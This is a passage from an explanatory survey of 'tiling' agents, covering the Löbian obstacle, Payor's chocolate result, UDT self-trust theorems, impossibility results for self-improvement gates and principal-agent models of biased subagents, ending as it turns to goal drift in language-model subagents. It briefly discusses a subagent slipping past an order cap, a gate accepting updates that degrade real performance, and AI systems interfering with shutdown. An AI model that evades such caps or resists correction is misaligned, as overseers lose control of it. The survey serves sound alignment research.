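One possible test for such conflict is whether another way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of every decision the agent makes. Demski considers this test reasonable, but not the only one. It gives a clear result in a symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, and pays $100 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $90 either way, while one that always refuses gains nothing, so refusing is worse even for an agent that cares only about the side of the coin it sees.

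The original version is less clear. An agent that has seen heads and cares only about that outcome does $10 better by refusing. Paying serves a shared purpose only if the agent still cares about what would have happened on tails. Demski allows that it might not, since an agent may want its utility in the real world and care about how the coin actually lands. He calls this part of his account unfinished. His account also seems to leave present bias unresolved, because we would first have to decide whether Monday's and Tuesday's choices share a purpose or belong to two agents with different purposes.

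The dispute often makes no difference to someone designing a subagent. Both sides would build one that pays in counterfactual mugging if they could build it before the coin toss. They disagree about what the creator should do if it faces the choice itself. They also disagree about what successor it should build when someone has already made a prediction from its old code, as in the blackmail example.

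### What the prior has to contain

Demski acknowledges a drawback of UDT. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs, and causal decision theory needs those plus the agent's view of causes. UDT also needs a prior, and it isn't obvious what prior a real agent has. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent pays if its prior probability of heads is below 10/11. Two agents with the same utility function and current beliefs can therefore act differently if they started with different priors.

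The problem is harder when the uncertainty is about mathematics. The predictor could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, asking for money if it is even and paying out if it is odd. An agent whose prior treats both as equally likely will still agree to pay after working out that the digit is even, whereas an agent that knew the digit from the start will refuse. Demski regards deciding which mathematical truths a prior should include as one of the main philosophical problems for UDT.

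A creator that builds a UDT successor therefore has to pass on more than its utility function. Suppose the creator has seen the coin land heads and gives the successor its current beliefs as a prior. The successor starts out certain of heads, so it values paying at −$10 and refuses, although its creator would have paid.

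## Whether a creator can justify trusting a successor it cannot predict

The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied keep their goals because they can predict what every modified version of themselves would do. A creator can rarely predict that much, especially when it builds a successor to be more intelligent than itself. If it could predict each of the successor's choices, it would have little use for the successor's intelligence.

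In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a creator that cannot predict what its successor will do. Such a creator must rely on general facts about how the successor works. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. In the mathematical versions, a creator may make claims about all its successor's actions, such as "it will take no action without a proof of safety", but may not assume that it knows any particular action.

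Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. Trust depends on which changes are available, so a shop might be content with how its courier chooses roads but still want to change how the courier stacks parcels. A property tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages with respect to every change that could remove the property.

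The definition can also apply between people and machines. People who trust an AI system in this sense do not want to alter its decisions, and an AI system that trusts people does not want to interfere when they modify it or switch it off. But trust can be a mistake, since a creator with false beliefs may be happy with a terrible successor. The harder question is whether the creator can have good reasons for its trust.

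### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after proving that it is safe. Suppose a creator of this kind writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements. T could be Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, because statements about programs and proofs can be coded as statements about numbers. The creator wants to build a successor that also acts only on such proofs in T but finds them faster.

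The creator would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The creator can establish the first step by reading the successor's code, and the third follows from the other two. The second looks harmless, but the creator's own rule obliges it to prove that step in T. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The creator then needs T to prove

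□φ → φ

whenever φ is a statement that some action is safe. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible in general. According to the theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence about itself, which we can call L: "If T proves L, then φ." Kurt Gödel's methods guarantee that T contains such a sentence. The argument then takes three steps:

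1. Suppose T proves L. T can confirm this, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. L and the fact that T proves L together give φ, so T proves φ as well. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if □L, then □φ".
2. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Combining this with the previous step, it proves "if □L, then φ". But that is exactly what L states, so T has proved L.
3. T can now confirm that it has proved L, and so it proves φ.

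Let φ be "burning down the warehouse is safe". If the creator could prove □φ → φ in T, meaning that φ is true if T proves it, then it could also prove φ, and its rule would let it burn down the warehouse. A system that accepted □φ → φ for every φ could prove anything, including 0 = 1.

This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises when the creator has to approve in advance every proof the successor might find, as it must when it cannot predict the successor. It does not arise when the creator can see the proof that an action is safe, because the creator can check that proof and reach the same conclusion. The obstacle can arise even when nothing is wrong with the successor, since if the axioms of T are true, everything the successor proves safe is safe.

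### Trust that runs out

A creator can justify trusting a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true, let T+2 add the same assumption about T+1, and so on. A creator that reasons in T+3 can approve a successor that reasons in T+2, which can approve one that reasons in T+1, which can approve one that reasons in T. The agent that reasons in T cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T.

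Starting from T+100 only makes the countdown longer. A creator could start from an infinite level, from which it can justify trusting T+n for every finite n, but it would have to give its successor T+n for some particular n, and the countdown would start from there. Higher infinite levels have the same problem, because any descending sequence of them ends after finitely many steps.

The loss at each generation affects mathematical ability as well as trust. In one mathematical game, a player cuts off a hydra's heads while new ones grow. For any particular height of hydra, Peano arithmetic can prove that the player will win whatever they do, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. A system that trusts Peano arithmetic can prove the general result. Each successor can therefore prove less than its creator, although the goal was to build a better one.

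One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's partial ways round the obstacle is an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next and none trusts itself. The simplest version fails because the first system can convert its own proofs into proofs in the second by raising every index by one, and so ends up trusting itself. They therefore had system n trust the next one only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. A system can check this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, which blocks the conversion.

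All the systems in the series trust T, so trust never falls below that level. But the first system can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that set theory contains a contradiction. An agent that believed this would be unsuitable for managing anything important.

Their other approach, called parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown number k to the system. If k is above 0 and a successor proves an action safe for k steps, its creator may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Every generation can use the same system because none of them knows what k is. Reasoning from outside the system, we can show that it stays consistent however large k is, so the chain of successors can be as long as we like. But it is unclear what k would mean to an agent that believed in it.

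*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended the positive results to worlds with a specific causal structure. In these worlds, certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves because they can prove the basic facts about their surroundings that the argument needs.

### Proving that there will be a proof

A puzzle from the LessWrong commenter cousin_it illustrates the obstacle. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but no chain of successors may lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

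The natural design accepts Y if T proves that Y is good, meaning that every program in every chain of accepted successors starting from Y takes the chocolate. This design is safe if T proves only truths, but it cannot accept a copy of itself. To accept a copy, T would have to prove that every program it can prove good is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this amounts to proving that T cannot prove that program good. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

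*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes one solution, in which a program X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X, where losing means reaching a refusal. A copy of X cannot lose sooner than X does, so X accepts it. X is also safe. It takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step, and neither can any successor it accepts. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, so its successors cannot either, and the same argument extends to any number of steps.

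Payor's solution, in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), instead changes what counts as good:

Good(X) = X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □Good(Y)

The program accepts Y exactly when it finds a proof of Good(Y). To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove that it takes the chocolate, which is easy, and that

for every Y, if □Good(Y), then □Good(Y)

which is trivially true. Under the old definition, the second half of this line would have been Good(Y) without the box, and that is the step Löb's theorem blocks. The program no longer tries to prove in advance that its successors will be safe. It proves that whenever it accepts one, there will be a proof of that successor's safety.

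This may look like cheating, and a similar-sounding earlier rule did fail. It let an agent take any action that was "safe, or provably acceptable by this same rule". Proving an action acceptable therefore made it acceptable, so by Löb's theorem every action was acceptable, including unsafe ones. Payor's definition avoids this because it joins its two conditions with "and". A program that refuses chocolate fails the first condition, whatever anyone can prove about its successors.

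Someone who trusts T can also recover the original guarantee. The first program takes the chocolate, and there is a proof that its successor is good. If T proves only truths, the successor is good and takes the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation. The program itself never reaches this conclusion because it still can't prove that T is trustworthy, so that trust has to come from the designer.

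Payor shows that the new program accepts the old program and everything the old program accepted. But the new program rejects a program that accepts successors if it finds a proof that a proof of their goodness exists. To accept that program, the new program would have to treat a proof that a proof exists as being as good as the proof itself, which requires trusting T. Payor calls the method brittle because it depends on adding an extra layer of proof in just the right place, and credits the idea to a comment made thirteen years earlier by someone called Giles.

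A reader asked whether a very small chance of failure might be acceptable in place of a proof. If each successor had to have a provable limit on its chance of refusing chocolate, and that limit started at 1 per cent and halved with every generation, the chance that no generation ever refused would stay above 98 per cent. With a constant 1 per cent risk, some generation would almost certainly refuse eventually. Payor agreed that realistic settings may call for high probability rather than certainty, but asked why an agent should trust its probabilities.

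### Three theorems about expected utility

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their own theorems, which they present as sketches for others to develop, are about agents that reason probabilistically and maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory (UDT).

In the model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. All three theorems conclude that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

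Theorem 1 shows that an agent using UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, has no need to modify itself in a fair world. A world is fair if a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++. Any policy that includes self-modification can be converted into one that doesn't by replacing each self-modification with its imitation and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. The behaviour is the same, so in a fair world the value is the same.

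Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. The agent settles everything in a single calculation, so no part of it has to trust another part whose choice it does not yet know. They also think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to choose its response to every situation in advance.

Theorem 2 applies to UDT 1.0, which considers one observation at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the game with the red and green buttons. An agent that is sure it will press red on the second attempt expects $5 from pressing red now. If it can instead press green now and rewire itself to press green on the second attempt, it expects $10, so it has a good reason to modify itself.

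To exclude such cases, the theorem adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. It says that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. As before, there is an equally good policy without self-modification. By Policy Coordination, that policy's action in the same situation is at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

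The theorem's weakness is that it assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Demski and colleagues write that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. The argument does not depend on how the agent makes those decisions.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

Theorem 3 also concerns UDT 1.0, but here the agent has to reason about its own way of deciding. It needs five assumptions:

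- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself to take a certain action later is worth the same as only pretending to, if the agent was going to take that action anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values "whichever later action belongs to the best combination" at least as highly as it values the best combination itself. ("Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option with the highest value.)
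- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will lead it to do.

A delivery robot packs its van on Monday and chooses among a thousand roads on Tuesday. On Monday it considers rewiring itself to take the hill road. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then taking the hill road anyway. That cannot be worth more than the best combination of packing and road.

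Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the robot expects at least as much from packing well and then taking the road that belongs to that best combination as it does from any rewiring. Action Coordination implies that its own rule will pick this road, and Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes it certain that it will follow the rule. Packing well and leaving Tuesday's choice alone is therefore at least as good as any rewiring.

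This fits the Vingean principle much better, because on Monday the robot doesn't know which road it will take. It trusts its later self because it knows what that self will be trying to do. This trust depends partly on a shared utility function. If Tuesday's robot maximised something else, Monday's robot could not be certain that its later self would follow the same rule, and the last step would fail.

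Most of the difficulty lies in Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the robot has studied the hill road and values the best packing with that road at 8, its highest estimate for any combination. It has not yet compared all thousand roads, and it values "whichever road turns out to be best" at only 7. These estimates are inconsistent, since the best road cannot be worse than the hill road, but a robot with limited computing power may not have noticed this. By its own estimates it gains 1 by rewiring itself to take the hill road, but it then loses the chance to use a better one.

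The assumption rules out such mistakes, but it is demanding. Besides knowing in general that choosing the best option brings the best result, the robot has to put the right number on that result, or a higher one, before it has found the option. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

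The assumption also allows any amount of overconfidence. A robot that valued its future choice at 20 would easily satisfy the assumption and would not rewire itself, even if rewiring would have helped. So the theorem can show that an agent will trust its later self, but we need other evidence that the later self deserves that trust.

Demski and colleagues admit other weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe, and they expect some limit to remain even in more realistic theorems, because an agent that must learn from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change. The agent must also assign probabilities to its own probabilities, and although a framework exists for doing this without contradiction, no real computer could run it. Finally, an agent that has not had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so it is doubtful whether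 UDT should defer to them.

Their model also treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In a follow-up paper later in 2025, Demski instead let every action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

### Learning how far to trust oneself

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) tries to replace the agent's perfect estimates with estimates that improve through experience. It first shows that if Faith in Joint Argmax is slightly false, so that the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, then modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone, because the error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. For the delivery robot, ε is 1, which is exactly what it expected to gain from rewiring itself.

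To make the error shrink, the paper next uses an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and tests hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended combination of actions with a promised reward. Under suitable conditions, the agent's average shortfall from the best combination tends to 0. Under further conditions on its other estimates, the average strength of its preference for modifying itself also tends to 0.

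Those conditions are still demanding. In one version, the probability of each later action must not depend on what the agent does now. A robot whose packing on Monday affects which road it takes on Tuesday would not meet this condition. A second version drops it but requires the agent's present choice to be the best one whatever the agent does later, and the agent may then miss the best overall result.

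In a third version, the agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It can do this without any irreversible self-modification. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, it learns the value of rewiring itself to take the hill road by pretending to rewire itself and then taking the hill road. This answers the worry that nobody can learn from a permanent change, but it only works if each combination's average reward stays the same, and it does not help an agent that acts only once.

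An average that tends to 0 is also weak protection against permanent changes. Suppose an agent wrongly prefers to rewire itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That is only 11 of the first 1,024 rounds and 21 of the first million or so, and the average goes to 0, but one of those rounds is enough for an irreversible mistake. The results also cover only changes within one agent with one set of estimates. The paper leaves open the case a creator usually faces, in which a separate successor has its own estimates.

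The work is an unsigned document on a website of research notes, with no sign of outside review, so it is best treated as an unchecked proposal for weakening the assumption.

### Why no test can approve every good successor

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers successors of every kind instead of one chosen design. It defines a gate as any automatic procedure that examines a proposed new version of an agent and always ends by accepting or rejecting it, and proves that no gate can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

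Their proof constructs a candidate program designed to defeat the gate. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 and 0 otherwise, and the present agent scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0, so accepting it was a mistake. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate prints 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

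Requiring the gate only to find one improvement among many proposals doesn't help, because the source of the proposals can include the same kind of troublesome candidate. A gate that uses coin tosses and errs at most a third of the time also fails, because a computer could simulate every possible series of tosses and follow the majority. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but it still exists.

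Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers whether a property such as safety survives a program's next self-modification. For some ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), according to which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

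Gumbau Mezquita then draws two conclusions that do not follow from the theorem: that no algorithm can decide whether the next modification will keep a program safe, even when the program is already known to be safe, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and after each modification the program gives no answer for any input except 0. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether a modification will keep a program safe is right about every safe program. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the program was safe to begin with.

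The impossibility results that do hold concern procedures that must give the right answer about every program, so they are compatible with the tiling results. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but a program that prints one word and ends clearly will. Similarly, a creator can look for one design that it is able to approve and reject all others, including many that would have been good, without having to judge every possible successor. Payor's chocolate program does this when it rejects the program that looks for proofs of proofs.

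Suppose a courier program can rewrite its route planner any number of times, but a component it cannot rewrite caps the van's speed at 50 kilometres per hour. The creator can certify, without predicting any routes, that every later version will respect the limit.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a more flexible method that requires a proof for each change a system makes to itself. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though it can rewrite itself. Moser and colleagues show that if the proof system proves only truths, this requirement never lets through a false improvement, but it also blocks infinitely many real ones. Proving that a candidate is better may require proving that the present agent would run forever without printing anything, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

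A creator can also settle for less than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle as limiting self-improvement without ruling it out, and considers approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Moser and colleagues likewise prove that a gate with a finite list of candidates can find an improvement whenever there is one, by running every candidate and judging each by what it does within a time limit. The candidate that contains a copy of the gate then fails, because the gate takes longer to run than the limit allows.

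But a successor that does better within the time limit may not be better at what the creator wants. In an example that follows their construction, an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to meet the gate's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent solve one more task quickly but lose the ability to solve another. The gate accepts every update because the score rises each time. After five updates the agent scores 5, but it can solve only five tasks. No candidate has tried to deceive the gate, and occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

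## How much difference a creator should accept

A creator that can't build or verify a perfectly faithful subagent may still gain by using an imperfect one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who hire financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees. They gain more from the adviser's knowledge than they lose from the difference in interests. To decide whether to accept such a difference, a creator has to compare using the subagent with whatever it could do without one.

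### Ordering ice

Suppose a shop has to order ice for tomorrow. The right amount depends on the weather and lies between 0 and 1 tonne. The shop's owner hasn't seen a forecast and thinks every amount in that range is equally likely. The loss is the square of the difference between the order and the right amount.

An owner who orders without help does best to order half a tonne, and the average loss is then 1/12. A subagent that knows the right amount but always orders b tonnes too much causes a loss of b². Delegating is therefore better when b² is below 1/12, so the owner can accept an excess of up to about 0.29 tonnes, which is more than a quarter of the whole range.

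The less the owner knows about the right amount to order, the more bias they can accept. If the right amount could lie anywhere in a range of width R, ordering without help gives an average loss of R²/12, so the owner can tolerate a bias of up to 0.29R. If a rough forecast narrows the range to 0.2 tonnes, the owner should accept a bias of only about 0.058 tonnes.

Real subagents also make mistakes. Suppose the subagent's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, with an average squared error of v, and the subagent adds b to it. The average loss is then

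v + b²

and delegating is better when b is below √(1/12 − v). For example, a subagent that learns only whether the right amount is above or below half a tonne has a v of 1/48, and the limit falls to 0.25. If it has an even chance of learning the exact amount and otherwise knows no more than the owner, v is 1/24 and the limit is about 0.20.

Uncertainty about the bias also increases the expected loss, because that loss depends on the average of b², not the average of b. A subagent that is certain to order 0.2 too much has an expected loss of 0.04. One that is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4 has the same average bias but an expected loss of 0.08.

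### Caps and advice

The owner can often do better by limiting what the subagent may order. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Bengt Holmström, who studied how much discretion to give an informed agent with different preferences. In the ice example, the best rule for a fully informed subagent is a cap of 1 − b tonnes. The cap limits over-ordering when the right amount is high and has no effect otherwise. It reduces the average loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3, which is below 1/12 for every bias under 0.5.

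The owner could instead ask the subagent for advice and place the order personally. But an owner who knows about the bias will subtract it from whatever the subagent reports. The subagent then has a reason to exaggerate further, so the owner can't take an exact figure at face value. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that such an adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

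In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) works out the intervals for squared errors and equally likely values. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the subagent's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the subagent can report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the owner orders 0.15 or 0.65. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the subagent wants 0.4, halfway between the two orders, so it has no reason to misreport. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the lower interval disappears and the advice is worthless.

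| Bias | Order without help | Ask for advice | Delegate | Delegate with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Delegating beats asking for advice at every bias below 0.29, and above that the advice contains no information. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually made the principal worse off, except when the conflict was extreme. A cap differs from advice because the owner fixes it in advance and can't use the subagent's choice against the subagent.

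### Is the closest match the best choice?

For a fixed v, the loss v + b² is smallest when b is 0. A principal should therefore appoint the agent whose preferences are closest to its own, a rule political scientists call the ally principle. According to *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010), the rule holds in the standard models when candidates differ only in their preferences. It can fail if they also differ in competence. For example, a subagent with a bias of 0.1 and a v of 0.04 has a loss of 0.05, while a perfectly informed one with a bias of 0.2 has a loss of 0.04.

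Jo showed that the principle can also fail when the subagent is an organisation. Suppose a shop owner wants the shop's van to travel at 50 kilometres per hour, but the courier likes to drive at 80. A manager can correct the courier, but only bothers to when the speed is more than 10 kilometres per hour from what the manager prefers. Under a manager who wants 50, the courier drives at 60. Under one who wants 40, the courier drives at 50, as the owner wants. The owner should therefore appoint a manager whose preferences differ from the owner's, to offset the courier's.

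Another exception arises when the subagent has to work to become informed. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, consider an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts with different beliefs. If the adviser's effort is fixed, a like-minded adviser is best, because one who disagrees may hide evidence that would move the decision away from what they think is right. But if the adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, the decision maker does better with an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly.

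An adviser who disagrees expects the evidence to bring the decision maker round. Suppose both are trying to estimate a number, each with a variance of 1, and a signal with the same variance would move their estimates halfway towards it. For a like-minded adviser, a signal that both can see cuts the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5. An adviser whose initial estimate is 1 higher also expects the signal to halve the disagreement, so the gain is

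0.5 + 1² − 0.5² = 1.25

If only the adviser sees the signal, the adviser has a further incentive to find evidence they can show. When they report nothing, the decision maker suspects them of hiding unwelcome evidence and moves the decision against their opinion.

Che and Kartik's adviser and decision maker differ only in belief, so the adviser is not a subagent with a different utility function. They found that a small difference in preference did not reliably help, because an adviser who merely wants a higher number doesn't expect the evidence to support one. The benefit of a difference in belief also depends on the decision maker making the final decision. An adviser who can make the decision has nobody to persuade, and in their model the best person to delegate to is like-minded.

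Ball and Gao found a case in which a delegating creator gains from a small difference in preferences. Their subagent starts out ignorant and chooses how hard to try to learn the truth. Suppose it has a bias of 0.1, so it would order 0.6 tonnes if it learned nothing. The owner forbids orders between 0.5 and 0.7. An ignorant subagent now finds 0.5 and 0.7 equally bad, and Ball and Gao assume that it breaks the tie in the owner's favour, so it orders 0.5, as the owner would have. The gap therefore makes ignorance worse for the subagent and better for the owner, and does little harm when the subagent learns the truth. An unbiased subagent that learned nothing would want 0.5, just as the owner would, so any gap that made ignorance worse for the subagent would hurt the owner equally. Ball and Gao prove that a slightly biased subagent is better for the owner than an unbiased one, for a range of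 assumptions about how much the subagent dislikes effort.

### Values, accuracy and reach

The ice example involves only one kind of decision and a bias that the owner understands. Herrmann and colleagues consider a creator that is uncertain about the subagent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its "reach", meaning the options and problems open to it. They ask when such a creator should trust the subagent with every decision, and when with only some.

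A creator trusts a subagent with every decision if it expects to do at least as well by delegating as by acting alone, whatever the options are. An earlier theorem by Dorst and others shows that this requires "total trust" when the two have the same utility function. Total trust means that whenever the creator learns that the subagent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, the creator then expects at least that amount too.

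The requirement is stricter if the creator and subagent may have different utility functions. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, for any two acts, if the creator would prefer one after learning exactly what the subagent believes and values, the subagent must prefer it too. They prove this by taking a single disagreement and constructing a choice that matters only in the situations where it occurs. Delegating that choice loses something in those situations and gains nothing elsewhere. The theorem assumes that the range of possible acts is wide enough to construct such a choice, and that the subagent is certain of its own beliefs and values.

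The courier that subtracts 1.5 for each breakage instead of 2 would fail this test. An owner who trusts it with every decision also trusts it with the one it got wrong, when the fast plan delivered 13 parcels.

A creator can tolerate disagreement when the set of decisions is restricted. In one example from the paper, a creator thinks there is an even chance of rain and will have to accept or refuse a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price it doesn't yet know. The subagent will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. The creator thinks the subagent is far too timid, and that it will certainly rain if the estimate is 60 per cent and certainly won't if it is 40. At a price of 0.5, the creator expects to gain 0.25 by delegating and 0 by acting alone, and delegating is no worse at any other price. They can still disagree about a bet, because if the subagent's estimate is 60 per cent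 and the price is 0.9, it will refuse a bet that the creator would then want to take.

Herrmann and colleagues also work through three examples in which Alice can open a box herself or let Bob decide whether to open it. Alice receives the value of the contents, which may be negative, if the box is opened, and nothing if it stays closed. The table gives her average payoff, calculated from the outcomes in the paper and ignoring any fee.

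| What Bob offers | Alice alone | With Bob | If Bob shared her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information, but his payoff from opening is 4 too high or 3 too low | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| Some information, but he values money by its square root | 0 | 22.92 | 29.17 |
| Access to two more boxes | 0.67 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

In the first example, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Bob can rule out one wrong value before choosing. This information would raise Alice's expected payoff by 0.33 if he shared her values, but his different payoffs lower it by 0.42, so she should open the box herself.

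In the second, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. Alice would not open it without help, because its average value is −12.5. Bob is worth up to about $22.92 to her. Herrmann and colleagues describe him as risk-averse, but taking square roots also shrinks the loss of 400 to 20. He therefore opens the box after ruling out the 25, while Alice would leave it shut given the same information.

The paper concludes that Alice should hire Bob even for a $50 fee, which seems wrong. She loses about $2 on average by the paper's own table of outcomes, which charges the fee only when Bob opens the box, and about $27 if she always pays. The error comes from the scoring rule, which adds up the losses from wrong choices and subtracts the gains from opening winning boxes. It counts a winning box left shut as a loss, so Alice scores poorly for refusing a gamble, even though refusing costs her nothing. Comparing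 average payoffs avoids this problem.

In the third example, Alice and Bob differ only in reach. They have the same values and beliefs, but Alice can face only three boxes, whereas Bob can also face two that never contain a loss. His average is higher because he meets better problems, and Alice could pay him up to about 1.23 a box. Herrmann and colleagues add that even a Bob who tried to harm Alice could be worth using if his worst option were better for her than her own best option. They also warn that reach can make things much worse when it includes worse options.

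### When possible harm grows with power

In the ice example, a more capable subagent is always better, because greater skill reduces v and leaves b unchanged. This assumes that the subagent wants only slightly too much ice. Another subagent may want more ice than that, but order only slightly too much because it lacks the means to order more.

Suppose a subagent of power k can learn which of k equal intervals contains the right amount, but orders 0.05k tonnes too much. Its average loss is

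1/(12k²) + (0.05k)²

| Power | Loss from ignorance | Loss from bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

The loss falls by almost two thirds between powers 1 and 2, but then starts to rise, and at power 6 the owner would do better without the subagent. An owner who saw only the initial fall might expect more power to help further. Better information can reduce the loss by at most 0.083, while the harm from the bias has no upper limit.

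The same comparison applies when the creator doesn't know whether a subagent is faithful. Suppose a faithful one brings a gain of 10 and an unfaithful one does harm of H. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of unfaithfulness is below 10/(10 + H). That limit is 50 per cent when H is 10, about 1 per cent when H is 1,000, and about 0.01 per cent when H is 100,000. If the gain grew as fast as the harm, the limit would stay at 50 per cent. The limit therefore falls as subagents become more powerful only if power increases the possible harm proportionally more than the possible benefit. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about capable agents with imperfect objectives gives one reason to expect that it can, though under strong assumptions.

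A creator may not discover the danger through experience in time. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a creator facing many similar choices could alternate between delegating and acting alone to learn which works better. They acknowledge that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, since the loss from one bad trial may exceed the gains from all the good ones.

A cap helps more. At power 6, the subagent orders 0.3 tonnes too much, and a cap of 0.7 tonnes would reduce the average loss from 0.092 to about 0.056, well below the owner's average loss of 0.083 when ordering without help. Even if the subagent always ordered as much ice as it could, a cap of half a tonne would leave the owner no worse off than ordering without help. But the cap protects the owner only if the subagent can't get round it, for instance by placing a second order with another supplier, and a more powerful subagent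 is more likely to find a way.

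## What experiments with language-model agents show

Language-model agents now routinely hand work to each other, so researchers can check some of this theory against what subagents do. In coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a main agent can split up a job and start subagents to do the parts. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes each subagent as having its own prompt, a restricted set of tools and a separate context window, which is the text a model can see while it works. When a subagent finishes, it returns its results to the main agent.

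Most of the experiments measure goal drift, which is behaviour that departs from an assigned goal. This doesn't show that the agent has a different utility function, since a false belief can lead to the same behaviour. At least four explanations are possible, and each suggests a test:

- The instructions were unclear. Clearer wording should then fix the problem.
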